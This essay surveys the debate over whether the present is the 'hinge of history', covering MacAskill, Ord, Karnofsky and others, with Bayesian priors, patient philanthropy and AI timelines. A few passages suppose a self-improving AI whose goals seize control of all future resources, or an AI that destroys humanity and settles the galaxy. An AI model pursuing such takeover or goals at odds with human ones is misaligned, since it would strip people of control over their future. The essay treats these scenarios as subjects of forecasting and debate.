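# MacAskill's "Are we living at the hinge of history?" and the debate over it

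## What does "the hinge of history" mean, and why does it matter to a donor?

The hinge of history hypothesis is the claim that we live at the most influential time ever or, in a second version, that people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live. Derek Parfit (1942–2017), a moral philosopher at Oxford, gave the claim its name. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time), opened the main debate about it in 2019 by arguing that it is very unlikely to be true. Much of that debate concerns probability and the future of technology, but it also matters to donors who care about the distant future, because they have to decide when to spend. They should spend now if nobody will ever again have such good opportunities, but if better ones lie ahead, they may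 do more good by investing the money and leaving it to people who will have those opportunities.

### What Parfit said

Parfit made the claim at least three times. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he wrote that the most important part of moral theory is the part about future generations, since "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". The phrase comes from the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011), where he wrote "We live during the hinge of history" and pointed to the speed of scientific and technological change, and to the powers people would soon have to transform their surroundings, themselves and their successors. He thought that if humanity acts wisely for a few centuries, it will survive its most dangerous period, and its descendants could then spread through the galaxy. In a talk at the Oxford Union in 2015 he went further, saying it now seemed fairly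 likely that the observable universe holds no other intelligent beings, so this might be the most critical period in the history of the universe. He said that only we could found a galaxy-wide civilisation lasting billions of years, and that "we could blow it, we could end it".

Parfit did not invent the expression. The popular historian Thomas Cahill had used *The Hinges of History* as the title of a book series since 1995, though his hinges were turning points in the past. MacAskill told Pablo Stafforini, who had pointed out the connection in a comment, that he took the phrase from Parfit on purpose. He had not known of the 1984 passage.

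Parfit asserted the claim in print without arguing for it. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, which later appeared in a volume on Parfit's legacy, MacAskill (2020) found only one argument for it from Parfit, in the Oxford Union talk. Parfit argued there that a large asteroid, or any of several other dangers, could end a species that lives on one planet. Once people have settled elsewhere, no single disaster of that kind can reach everyone, so the years before then are the most dangerous. Others have since defended the claim at length. The *Hinge of history* entry on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, lists the philosopher Toby Ord and the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky among its explicit supporters.

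### Two worldviews behind the claim

People who think the present is a hinge usually start from longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the very long-run future matter most, or at least enormously. Civilisation might last for billions of years and settle other solar systems, so when we weight each possible outcome by its probability, nearly all value lies far in the future. Longtermism does not imply that the present is special. A longtermist who saw no chance of this century being the most influential ever could still act for the long run by saving for people who will live at a more influential time. But in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, the forum post that he developed into the paper, MacAskill (2019) found it striking how often the two beliefs went together. His impression was that many longtermists he knew would give a probability above 30 percent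 to this century being the most influential ever.

MacAskill names two worldviews that might lead a longtermist to think we live at the hinge of history. On the first, we live in a time of perils: extinction risk is unusually high now and will fall to a very low level if we survive. The astronomer Carl Sagan introduced the term in 1994. Nuclear weapons gave humanity the power to destroy itself, and synthetic biology may soon allow someone to build a pathogen that could kill everybody. On this view, if we survive the next few centuries, we will have either learned to control such technologies or spread to other planets. The risk has to be unusually high now because a later century with higher risk may matter more than ours, and if the risk stays high for ever, humanity probably has no long future to protect. People today must also be able to reduce the risk at an unusually low cost, since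 a danger that nobody can do anything about gives a donor no reason to spend.

The second worldview is value lock-in, a point after which the values then dominant determine the future indefinitely, for example through advanced AI. MacAskill associates it above all with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In their scenario, engineers build an AI that can improve its own intelligence. Each improvement makes the next one easier, and within days or weeks the system may be more intelligent than all of humanity combined. Its goals, or those of the people controlling it if anyone had managed to, would then determine what happens to every resource that anyone could ever reach. Genetic engineering or much better brainwashing might have a similar effect, because they could let one generation choose the motives of the next. C. S. Lewis had already described this possibility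 in *The Abolition of Man*, where one dominant age controls all later ones.

A time of perils could last for several centuries, while in a lock-in through AI, almost everything that matters would happen within a few decades. The two views therefore have quite different implications for a donor deciding what to do this year.

### Influentialness

Parfit's words "important" and "critical" are vague, and MacAskill replaces them with a measure he calls influentialness, which is how much expected good a unit of resources can do if someone spends it on direct work at a given time rather than investing it. Suppose you could give one extra unit of resources to a longtermist living at either of two times, who would have to spend it on direct work. In the forum post, MacAskill defines the more influential time as the one you would choose. Money is a poor unit for comparing eras, so he suggested one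 megajoule of stored energy, which might be grain in the past, oil today and antimatter in the future.

Because the measure is per unit of resources, a century full of great events need not score highly. The twentieth century may have been a bigger deal than the seventeenth, but a single altruist might have had more effect in the seventeenth if, as MacAskill supposes, only a fifth as many people were alive then.

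The measure also depends on what people at the time know. Hunter-gatherers could do more to speed up technological progress than anyone can now, but they could not have known that innovation was a good way to help the distant future. MacAskill would call their time pivotal but not influential. Someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would go on to do, and could have talked him out of politics, would have been highly influential even if they had kept silent, because influence in this sense means having the opportunity and the knowledge to use it. So we might live at a pivotal time and still do better to pass our money on, because we understand so little about how to spend it.

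We judge that understanding by our own present probabilities. MacAskill gives an example in which you have a 60 percent chance of making the right decision with some resources, a right decision is worth 1, and a wrong one is worth nothing. If you expect a later person to have an 80 percent chance, you should hand the resources over, even if doing so loses up to 0.2 units of value. Better options in the future can also be a reason to wait. Suppose your best option today is worth 1, and a later person has an even chance of an option worth 2 or one worth 0.5. Waiting is worth 1.25 on average. If the chance of the better option is only 10 percent, waiting is worth 0.65 on average, and you should spend the money yourself.

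Lastly, influentialness excludes the good a donor could do by investing money to be spent later. As long as investments grow reliably, an earlier generation can always match a later one by investing its money and passing on the larger sum. If the measure included this, earlier times would almost automatically count as more influential, and the measure could not help anyone decide whether to invest.

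MacAskill departs somewhat from Parfit's claim, and says he is not trying to interpret Parfit. Parfit spoke of "the next few centuries". In the 2019 post, MacAskill asks whether *this* century is the most influential ever. In the 2020 paper, he asks whether we, now, are among the most influential people, say the top million, out of the astronomical number who will live if civilisation spreads to the stars. The paper refers to people as well as times because people alive at the same time have very different opportunities. A poor farmer in the Central African Republic, for example, has no access to whatever chances the present offers for protecting the long-run future.

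MacAskill makes a narrower claim than Parfit's because he wants it to guide donors. If the best moment to spend is still to come, the advice today is to save, whether that moment is one century away or ten. There is a case for spending at once only if our own lifetimes are far more influential than the times that follow. The narrower claim is reasonable for his purpose, but someone who expected the decisive events around the year 2200 would accept Parfit's claim and reject MacAskill's.

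### Giving now or giving later

The case for saving begins with compound interest. At a real return of 5 percent a year, a sum grows about 17,000-fold in two centuries (1.05 to the power of 200). Much of that growth only keeps pace with the world economy. If the return is one percentage point above the economy's growth rate, the fund's share of the economy grows about sevenfold over the same period (1.01 to the power of 200). The delay matters little to a longtermist, since two centuries are a tiny part of a future that might run to billions of years. MacAskill's idea of investment includes time spent persuading more people to share the donor's aims, as well as money in the markets.

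Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford, built a formal model of the choice, which MacAskill uses to explain where influentialness fits in. In the model, the good a philanthropist does at a given time depends on how much they spend then, how quickly the returns to extra spending diminish, and a scale factor for the opportunities available at that time. MacAskill calls this scale factor "influentialness"; Trammell called it "hingeyness", which MacAskill found too unserious. The model accounts separately for the yearly chance of extinction or lock-in, by discounting everything that comes later.

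Suppose that the good done rises with the square root of the sum spent, so that four times the money does twice the good. A fund that has grown 17,000-fold then does about 130 times as much good. A donor choosing between spending everything now and spending everything in 200 years should spend now only if the present is more than 130 times as influential. If the fund's share of the economy matters rather than its absolute size, that threshold drops to less than three. The decision therefore depends heavily on whether absolute or relative wealth determines how much a donor can influence the future.

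A patient donor's decision also depends on other donors. Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, studied how a patient donor should account for the effect of their spending on less patient donors. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, found that in the simplest settings patient donors pay nothing early on and impatient donors pay nothing later. If impatient donors will pay for today's work anyway, the patient donor can leave it to them.

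MacAskill thinks that, on this reasoning, it will eventually make sense to spend, because the growth of knowledge will slow at some point, making waiting less useful, and each generation that waits has a little less future left to influence.

The more serious objections concern whether the money would survive. A government can tax a large old fund heavily, seize it, or change the law under which it exists. The trustees' aims may come to differ from the founder's. Nobody has shown a reliable way to preserve both a fund and its purpose for many centuries. Even a 1 percent chance each year of losing the fund, whether to the state or to trustees with other aims, is enough to cancel the sevenfold gain in expectation. With the 17,000-fold figure, the same risk still leaves an expected gain of more than 2,000-fold.

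MacAskill answers that even a very low probability of success might be worth a great deal, because a fund that lasted could end up owning a significant fraction of the world's wealth. He may be right, but his argument relies on a small chance of an enormous payoff, and in the same paper he lists such cases among the problems for which moral philosophy has no good theory yet.

Bouchard (2025) raised a different objection in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*. If a foundation gave $10 billion to poor people today, they could invest it themselves in an index fund at 7 percent, so the foundation needs a reason to hold it for them. This objection applies to a donor who wants to relieve poverty, but less strongly to a longtermist, whose intended beneficiaries do not exist yet and so cannot invest the money themselves.

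### Patient philanthropy in practice

This strategy of investing money now to do more good with it later, perhaps centuries later, is called patient philanthropy. Its best-known vehicle, the Patient Philanthropy Fund, is small. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, set it up in November 2021 with $1 million from early supporters. Founders Pledge's *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund* set thresholds of $10 million for a wider range of investments and $100 million for independence, which could also come after ten years if the fund had at least $10 million by then. Trammell sits on the fund's management committee.

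Three years later the fund held about $2.6 million, in a global index fund. In *What the Patient Philanthropy Fund has achieved in its first three years* (2024), Founders Pledge told readers they might multiply their giving by 750,000, which is roughly what 7 percent a year yields over 200 years. Adding two percentage points to the annual return raises MacAskill's 17,000 more than fortyfold, which is a reason to treat any such figure with caution. Founders Pledge also acknowledged that some donors were reconsidering patient giving because experts now expected advanced AI sooner. It advised them to hedge by giving both to the patient fund and to a sister fund that spends on catastrophic risks today.

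The fund still has only about $3.2 million invested, according to Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund* page. It makes one small grant a year to keep in practice, and in September 2025 it gave $5,393 to METR, an organisation that measures how fast AI capabilities are advancing. Founders Pledge described 2025 as the kind of quiet year that the strategy calls for. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income, no longer recommends the fund because of a general change in which evaluators it relies on. It still accepts donations for the fund.

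Individual donors have moved faster. Jeff Kaufman and his wife had given away half their income since 2014. In 2025 they drew on savings to give 81 percent, because they believed they were in a critical window for preventing an AI disaster, as Kaufman explained in *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*. *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (Dickens 2026) models how fast to empty a charitable account if money stops mattering after the "singularity", the point at which AI transforms everything. On that assumption, donors can't count on centuries of compound growth.

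MacAskill does not accept the assumption. He has told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that he now takes seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years, and he now argues for saving over a similarly short period. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2026 podcast about research in progress, he argued that large donors should keep most of their money for the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI capabilities rise extremely fast. Investments could plausibly grow 10- to 100-fold by then, and donors could buy AI labour for work they struggle to hire people to do today. To guard against a change of heart, a donor might irrevocably hand control to an independent foundation bound by a constitution. MacAskill thinks the case is much weaker for small donors. He also worries that it might fail altogether if good large-scale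 giving depends on slow real-world learning that AI labour cannot speed up.

*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, an August 2026 reply from the charitable funding platform Manifund, quantifies the disagreement. In a draft, MacAskill had estimated that a large donor might give away 5 percent of the current budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thinks 30 to 50 percent is more accurate. Its main argument is again about relative wealth. Suppose a donor with $1 billion could supply half of this year's funding. If the donor waits for the money to grow tenfold, the fortunes of other future donors who hold AI shares will have grown tenfold too, and $10 billion will be a small share of funding that has reached a trillion dollars a year. A large influx is plausible, since EA Funds, a group of grantmaking funds, cites an estimate that AI wealth could add $37 billion to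 $100 billion a year to philanthropy. Manifund adds that new organisations need calendar time to find out what works, so spending now creates opportunities to spend later.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued more bluntly that anyone who expects an intelligence explosion soon should spend "as quickly as possible", as quoted in a forum discussion of *Contra MacAskill*. A commenter there attributed the disagreement with MacAskill to different views of what is at stake. MacAskill believes that the futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in value, so steering towards the best of them matters more than preventing extinction, and the time to do that may come during the explosion. For someone who mainly fears that humanity won't survive the explosion, money held back until then may arrive too late.

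## Is it too improbable that we live at the most influential time?

MacAskill's main reason for doubting that now is the time to spend is an argument about probability. Civilisation may last for an enormous number of centuries, and only one of them can be the most influential. He thinks it would be an extraordinary coincidence if that century were ours, and that nobody has evidence strong enough to make it believable. His critics mostly dispute how improbable it was before considering the evidence.

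### The base-rate argument

The argument starts from a prior, the probability you give a claim before weighing the specific evidence for it. MacAskill sets his prior using the self-sampling assumption, the rule that you should treat yourself as a random pick from all the people in a given possible world. If you are one of 5.4 million people living in Scotland, your prior for being among its 100 funniest is 100 in 5.4 million.

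In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill estimated the prior probability that this century is the most influential. He gave civilisation a 0.01 percent chance of lasting a trillion years, until about when the last stars form. That chance alone makes the expected future at least a million centuries long, so he set the prior at 1 in 1 million. He thought this was too low, because later centuries have fewer people after them to influence. Counting only the first tenth of those centuries gives 1 in 100,000.

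In the 2020 paper, MacAskill bases the prior on the number of people. If a billion people live per century for the billion years that Earth stays habitable, the total is 10,000 trillion. If their descendants also settle one in a thousand of the Milky Way's stars, it is about a trillion trillion. The prior that we are among the million most influential people is then one in a million trillion, which MacAskill compares to the chance of dealing three royal flushes in a row. With only a hundred trillion people to come, the prior is still 1 in 100 million.

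Evidence can overcome a tiny prior. It multiplies the odds of a claim by the Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Raising a probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of about 10,000, and raising it from 1 in 100 million takes about 10 million. A randomised trial that just reaches statistical significance has a Bayes factor of around 3, and statisticians call 100 "decisive". The cases for the time of perils and for value lock-in are informal arguments about future events, and MacAskill cannot see how they could be thousands of times as strong as a good trial. This comparison overstates the gap, because nine independent pieces of evidence, each as strong as that trial, would have a combined Bayes factor above 10,000. However, informal arguments about the same future technology are rarely independent.

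MacAskill also estimated the Bayes factor directly. He assumed that people in just one of the past hundred centuries would have had strong-seeming evidence that they lived at the hinge. He considers this conservative, because the rise of Christianity, the Reformation and the world wars are all candidates. On this assumption, such evidence turns up at least 1 percent of the time when the claim is false, so the factor is at most 100. A factor of 100 would raise a prior of 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. In 2019, after allowing for ways in which our time is unusual, he put his credence between 0.1 and 1 percent, though he said the range felt "very made-up and very unstable".

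MacAskill adds that the claim is "fishy" as well as improbable. Any particular order of a shuffled deck has a probability of about 1 in 10^68, but if you deal a random-looking sequence, you still believe what you see. If you deal every suit in perfect order, you conclude that nobody shuffled the deck. Even if you had thought the chance of that was only one in a million, it explains the cards far better than luck does. Similarly, he argues, if we conclude that we live at the most influential time ever, we are more likely to have made a mistake in our reasoning than to be right.

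MacAskill gives several reasons to expect people to mistakenly think their own time is the most influential. Present events are more vivid to us than past or future ones. Li Si, a philosopher of the Qin dynasty, told his ruler that the chance to unify China was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". People who want more action against extinction, MacAskill included, have a motive to overstate the risk. People have also misjudged new technologies, and he mentions alarm about trains and bicycles. One commenter pointed to the opposite error. Lucretius and Newton both explained the inventions of their day by supposing that the world was young, and so missed how unusual their times were. MacAskill replied that such errors give no reason to be confident now.

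The simulation argument is a special case of this suspicion. Our descendants would probably simulate the most influential period more than any other, so seeming to live in it makes it more likely that we are in a simulation, where work on the long-run future matters much less. MacAskill would rather conclude that some of the arguments that we live at the hinge are weak. The researcher Carl Shulman replied that people at the real hinge could affect so many lives that their choices would still dominate the expected-value calculation.

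### Ord's falling prior

Toby Ord agreed, in a comment on the post, that the evidence probably could not overcome a prior as low as MacAskill's, but he thought the prior was wrong. Extinction and permanent lock-in can each happen only once, and either one rules out later turning points, so early centuries are more likely to contain the decisive event than late ones. Shulman pointed out that if the yearly chance of extinction or lock-in were 1 in 1,000, one of them would almost certainly happen within a million years. The expected chance per year must therefore fall steeply over time.

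To show how fast a prior might fall, Ord used a rule that goes back to Laplace. Suppose the event has the same chance *p* of happening in every period, but we do not know *p*, and at the start every value between 0 and 1 seems equally likely. The chance of getting through *n* periods without the event is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so a long quiet stretch makes high values of *p* implausible. Weighting each value of *p* by that chance and taking the average gives the probability for the next period:

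∫ *p*(1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2), with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

Ord prefers the Jeffreys prior, which gives extra weight to values of *p* near 0 and 1. The same calculation then gives 1/(2*n* + 2).

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If the event has not happened yet, its chance of happening this century is 1 in 2,002 by Laplace's rule and 1 in 4,002 by Jeffreys's. But Ord thinks we should measure time in lives, because far more people are alive now than in most of the past. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive today, by his figures, so the coming century counts as a twentieth of human history. That raises the chances to roughly 1 in 20 and 1 in 40, respectively. Another commenter counted years lived rather than lives and got between 1 in 14 and 1 in 7.

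The choice of prior matters enormously. Here is what happens if we apply the same Bayes factor of 100 to each:

| Prior | Before the evidence | After a Bayes factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's paper, a hundred trillion people to come | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million |
| MacAskill's post, by centuries | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Ord, Jeffreys, by centuries | 1 in 4,002 | 2.4% |
| Ord, Laplace, by centuries | 1 in 2,002 | 5% |
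| Ord, Jeffreys, by lives | 1 in 40 | 72% |
| Ord, Laplace, by lives | 1 in 20 | 84% |

These figures answer different questions. MacAskill's priors give the chance that we live at the most influential time, while Ord's formula gives the chance that a decisive event happens this century, whether or not we can do anything about it. MacAskill derived the factor of 100 for his own claim, so in the last four rows it only illustrates how sensitive the result is.

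MacAskill objected, among other things, that the result of Ord's method depends on when you start counting. Laplace's rule gives this century a chance of more than 20 percent if you start at the industrial revolution, about 250 years ago, but about 1 in 2 million if you start at the first mammals, some 200 million years ago. Ord answered that counting lives rather than centuries makes the starting point matter less, at least within human history, because populations were tiny for so long.

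The probabilities also don't sum to 1 if we apply the rule to a superlative such as "most influential". If exactly three people will ever live, the rule gives the first a 1/2 chance of being the most influential, the second 1/2 × 1/3, and the third 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4. The total is 3/4, although one of them must be the most influential. For an event such as lock-in, the remaining 1/4 is the chance that it never happens in their lifetimes. The rule therefore cannot be a prior for MacAskill's claim, but the example is not an objection to Ord's own claim.

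Laplace's rule gives strange results for other superlatives too. It implies that the first person ever to live should have been 50 percent confident of being the strongest person ever, even knowing that billions would follow. Ord said he would not use the rule there, but only where nobody knows how many people are to come or where an early event prevents later ones. He acknowledged that the rule also gives a lock-in of specific values, such as fascist ones, the same probability as a lock-in of any values at all. He suggested adjusting the starting probability for each kind of event.

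The most damaging point for Ord came when he was asked how likely his prior made it that the most influential century is already behind us. He replied, "Quite high". By Laplace's rule, the chance of getting through 2,000 centuries without the event is 1 in 2,001, so we should be astonished that it has not happened. Ord thought this counted against the prior without quite ruling it out. It also weakens his suggestion that anyone unsure between the two priors should mix them. If you had given them equal weight before human history began, the absence of the event since then would have reduced the weight on Laplace's rule to about 1 in 2,000. When a commenter pointed this out, Ord agreed that it might remove the effect he had relied on.

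In the paper, MacAskill calls Ord's proposal a "red herring". He accepts that early people are more likely to be influential, but treats this as evidence to weigh afterwards rather than as part of the prior. This choice should not matter much, provided that the consideration is counted only once and given its full weight. Ord's formula probably gives it too much weight, but MacAskill's objections do not refute his weaker claim that the chance must decline over time.

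### Does a vast future belong in the claim?

Ord also objected that MacAskill's prior implies almost no chance of extinction in the next century. William Kiely, another commenter, illustrated this with a model in which there is a 10 percent chance that this century is the last and a 90 percent chance that civilisation lasts 1,000 centuries. This century is certain to be the most influential of those remaining if it is the last, and has a 1 in 1,000 chance if it is the first of 1,000, so the overall prior is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001, or about 10 percent. MacAskill had averaged the possible lengths first, which in this model gives about 900 centuries and a prior of 1 in 900, roughly a ninetieth of the correct figure.

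Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, states the error in general form. Let *N* be the number of people alive now or still to come, in millions. If we knew *N*, the self-sampling assumption would make our chance of being among the top million 1/*N*. Since we don't, we have to average 1/*N* over its possible values. That average, E(1/*N*), can be vastly larger than one divided by the average population, 1/E(*N*). If there is a 10 percent chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last generation, that possibility alone contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, which is thirteen orders of magnitude above one in a million trillion. The number is still small, largely because only one in 7,700 people alive today could be in the top million. A donor who knows that very few people are trying to influence the distant future can narrow the set of candidates considerably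 further.

MacAskill told Kiely that he had "messed up this bit". In March 2020 he edited the post to say that the prior is 1/*n* conditional on civilisation lasting *n* centuries, and that the claim to discuss is that we live in the most influential century *and* have an enormous future ahead. The paper includes the vast future in its definition of the hinge. This corrects the arithmetic, because 1/*N* is tiny once we assume a huge *N*.

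Mogensen objects that MacAskill's definition "changes the subject". Parfit thought the present was a hinge because humanity might not survive it. On that definition, anyone who knew that we lived at the hinge would also know that humanity would survive, and so would have no reason to work on preventing extinction.

MacAskill's version does raise a difficulty for some of his opponents. Ord puts existential risk this century at about one in six. Someone who accepts that figure, thinks the survivors' descendants will fill the galaxy, and believes that our actions now decide the outcome has to give MacAskill's combined claim a high probability, and so has to explain how they overcame the prior. For a donor, though, Mogensen is right. As Kiely pointed out, a world in which humanity dies out soon may be one in which somebody could have prevented it. Direct work would have mattered most in that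 world, but MacAskill's definition excludes it.

Even the combined claim is less improbable than its prior suggests. If a trillion trillion people will ever live, the chance that a random one of them is among the first 100 billion or so is about 1 in 10 trillion. But if the future is that large, we can tell by counting that we are among those early people. Ordinary evidence has therefore overcome most of the improbability, and the remaining dispute is over whether early people have unusual influence. MacAskill agrees that we should update substantially on living early, in a small civilisation on a single planet. He thinks this makes the next few thousand years special, but not our own lifetimes in particular.

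But the prior is not tiny if the question covers only the next thousand years or so. In *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?*, Ben Snodin supposes that there will be one 20-year period in the next 1,000 years when donors should spend rather than save. The prior for being in it now is 1 in 50, and a Bayes factor of 100 would raise that to 67 percent. MacAskill also considers a thousand-year version and still finds it unlikely that we are the most influential people, but with a prior of 1 in 50, the answer depends on the evidence about this century.

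Shulman noticed that the base-rate argument counts against patient philanthropy as much as against spending now. If money can grow exponentially for centuries, then the first few billion people able to invest it have a greater opportunity than almost anyone who comes later, and that would make us extraordinary too.

### What should a donor in 1600 have done?

MacAskill's second argument is inductive and does not depend on a prior. He asks us to imagine a well-educated European in 1600 who wanted to help the distant future. This person probably believed that witches could summon storms and that mice grew out of piles of straw. They had no idea how long humanity might last, could do nothing about an asteroid, and took slavery and torture for granted. They would have done better to pass their resources on to us. MacAskill thinks the same is true of people in 1920 and 1970, though less clearly,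 since scientists worked out the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s and population ethics became a serious field only after 1984. He concludes that we should pass our resources on as well, because knowledge has been the main reason influence has increased, and it should keep growing.

The recent part of this trend is doubtful. MacAskill had written in the post that even a few decades ago an altruist would not have thought of the risks from AI or synthetic biology. Shulman replied that Turing and other pioneers had discussed the dangers of AI, and that people had worried about engineered plagues since the early twentieth century. MacAskill conceded that his claim was "probably just wrong". As for moral progress, Snodin suspects that some of it is only apparent, a matter of fashion, and that past values seem better the closer they are to ours. If so, future people may just want different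 things, and we have less reason to trust them with our money.

Mogensen finds it odd that later people would have more influence, since earlier people can affect everything that comes after them and later people cannot affect the past. The explanation must be that MacAskill's measure leaves out investment, but the line between investment and direct spending is unclear. Recruiting altruists counts as investment, yet MacAskill suggests that someone in 1600 might have had great direct influence by shaping a society's values, for example through religious institutions. If investment meant any use of resources to benefit the distant future, all longtermist work would be investment, and longtermists would have no choice to make between investing and spending directly.

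Even with a clear line, the trend may not help a donor decide whether to spend or invest. Suppose that both have always done equal amounts of good and have become steadily more effective. A donor today would have no reason to prefer either, but someone who looked only at the rising returns to spending would conclude that they should wait. To support saving with the historical record, one would have to compare the two options at each date, which MacAskill does not do.

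Shulman disputes the trend itself. He argues that the advantage of living when few other people are alive shrinks greatly as civilisation grows. The first people to enter a field also achieve the most. Founding AI safety or population ethics did far more per person than expanding either by 1 percent does now. He therefore thinks one extra altruist, even without hindsight, may have been able to do much more to reduce existential risk in 1960 than now. He would even defend some direct work in 1600, such as supporting the young institutions of science.

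MacAskill answered that nobody in 1600 could have known that science was a good way to help the distant future. He also pointed out that if we can't steer the long run better than chance until we have computers the size of solar systems, the most influential people will live in a very populous age.

MacAskill was more receptive to Shulman's point about neglect. Very few people now try to help the distant future, but some do, and he said this was a "pretty good" reason to think the present unusually influential, one he had left out of the post. Shulman expects the advantage to fade as more people take up the work, leaving each of them less influential than those who started earlier.

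## Does AI make this century pivotal, and why did MacAskill change his mind?

The world economy grows by about 3.5 percent a year, and it cannot keep growing that fast for long. MacAskill's 2020 paper borrows a calculation from the economist Robin Hanson to show why. If the economy grew by even 2 percent a year for 10,000 years, it would have to produce 10^19 times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. Fast growth must therefore be a brief period in any long history, and we are living in it. New technologies also arrive faster during such a period, so it is more likely to contain whichever invention determines the future. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument that our time is unusually influential. He says that if you see even a 10 percent chance that the most influential time falls in a period of very fast growth, you should assign at least a 10 percent probability to the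 claim that we live in the most influential 10,000 years.

MacAskill replies that growth sets apart a period of a few millennia, which is no reason to single out our own lifetimes within it. He adds that rapid change may make longtermists less influential, because nobody can reliably plan projects for the distant future when technology is changing quickly. In a stable world, longtermists could take on the best of these projects, since most people neglect work whose benefits are so far off.

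His first reply concedes a lot, because spreading the 10 percent evenly over a hundred centuries gives this century 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the prior he used in 2019. Elsewhere he suggests that growth may slow sharply within a century or so, because the richest economies are already slowing and populations may shrink. He uses this to argue that humanity may stay on Earth for many thousands of years. But if growth does slow that soon, the period of fast growth will last three or four centuries in all, and spreading the 10 percent over those centuries gives each about 3 percent.

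We can't tell from growth which invention will be decisive, but most people who expect a decisive invention this century think it will be AI. Ord, for example, attributes almost two-thirds of his one-in-six estimate of existential risk to AI whose goals conflict with ours.

### Karnofsky's argument for this century

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made the case at length in 2021 in *The Most Important Century*, a series of posts on his blog Cold Takes. He says he was sceptical for years because any such claim felt too wild to believe, but he argues that every view of humanity's future is wild. He thinks our descendants will probably be able to settle the galaxy at some point, and no other species seems to have done it. Whether this takes 500 years or 100,000, the delay would be too short to see on a timeline of the galaxy's history, and we would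 still be among the first of a staggering number of people. Someone who thinks it will never happen has to explain what will prevent it. Human extinction might not, since an AI that destroyed us could settle the galaxy itself.

So far, this shows only that we live in an unusual era. To narrow it down, Karnofsky looks at economic growth in *This Can't Go On*. He calculates that at 2 percent a year the economy would double every 35 years, and that after 8,200 years it would equal several of today's world economies for every atom in the galaxy. Some readers objected that wealth can grow without using more matter, because people might find ever more valuable uses for the same atoms. Karnofsky replied with an extreme case in which every atom in the galaxy is a person, and each second of each person's life is worth as much as the world now produces in a year. Growth of 2 percent would take the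 economy past even that level in about 9,000 years.

Growth must therefore slow down, end in a catastrophe, or speed up until it reaches physical limits. Karnofsky takes the last possibility seriously. An economy that doubled every year could keep growing at that rate for at most 250 years, and one that doubled every month could do so for at most 20 years.

*The "most important century" blog post series*, his short summary, explains what could cause such an explosion. For most of history, more resources supported more people, who had more ideas, which produced more resources. This feedback loop broke a couple of centuries ago, when extra wealth began to make people richer instead of more numerous. AI that could automate science would restore the loop, because more resources would buy more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. Karnofsky calls this kind of AI PASTA, for "Process for Automating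 Scientific and Technological Advancement". Standard economic models imply that it would make growth keep accelerating, at least until it reached some physical limit.

The historical evidence for this loop is less clear. David Roodman of Open Philanthropy fitted a curve to past growth and projected an explosion between 2043 and 2065, but his model does not easily account for a change as sudden as the industrial revolution. Growth may instead have come in a series of separate eras, each with its own rate. Hanson modelled history that way in 2000 and still found it hard to avoid concluding that a new era could begin within a century, with the economy doubling every two weeks or less.

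Karnofsky expects PASTA this century because computing power is getting cheaper. He relied mainly on Bio Anchors, a method that estimates when it will be affordable to train an AI as large as a human brain. Under its projections, a developer could afford as much computation by 2100 as all animal brains have performed over the course of evolution. In 2021 he forecast a chance of more than 10 percent that such AI would exist by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060, and about two-thirds by 2100. If it did, he saw at least an even chance that humans as we know them would soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happened too, he saw at least an even chance that whatever replaced them could create a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation lasting billions of years. Multiplying these gives about a 1 in 3 chance that humans lose their central role and a 1 in 6 chance that their replacements could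 create such a civilisation. This roughly matches the 15 to 30 percent chance he gives of this being the most important century "in one sense or another".

### How strong does the evidence have to be?

Karnofsky responds to MacAskill's paper in his post *Forecasting transformative AI*. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the prior for any one century being the most important is below 1 in 10 million. Karnofsky instead asks when a species that already has computers and space probes will start to settle the galaxy. If there is a 10 percent chance that this happens within 10,000 years, the chance averages 1 in 1,000 per century. He accepts that his own estimate is still about a hundred times higher and that evidence about AI has to justify the difference.

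Raising Karnofsky's prior of 1 in 1,000 to 15 percent takes a Bayes factor of about 180, and raising it to 30 percent takes about 430. MacAskill had allowed a factor of at most 100, which gives 9 percent. He and Karnofsky therefore disagree about the strength of the evidence by a factor of roughly two to four if they use Karnofsky's prior, and by a factor of millions if they use the priors in MacAskill's paper.

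Karnofsky also cites an Open Philanthropy report that forecasts human-level AI almost entirely from how long and how hard people have tried to build it. The report extends the kind of reasoning behind Laplace's rule, which Ord had used, and starts counting in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Its best guesses for the chance of human-level AI are 8 percent by 2036, 13 percent by 2060 and 20 percent by 2100. MacAskill had objected that the starting point in Ord's version was arbitrary. That choice matters much less in the report's method, because even if people had been trying for 10,000 years, most of the researchers and computing power would still belong to recent and coming decades.

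If we use 20 percent instead of Karnofsky's two-thirds, his two results fall to 10 and 5 percent, still well above the 0.1 to 1 percent that MacAskill gave in 2019. But the two 50 percent chances that Karnofsky assigns to what happens after PASTA arrives are his own judgement, with no base rate to support them, and they affect the result as much as the date does.

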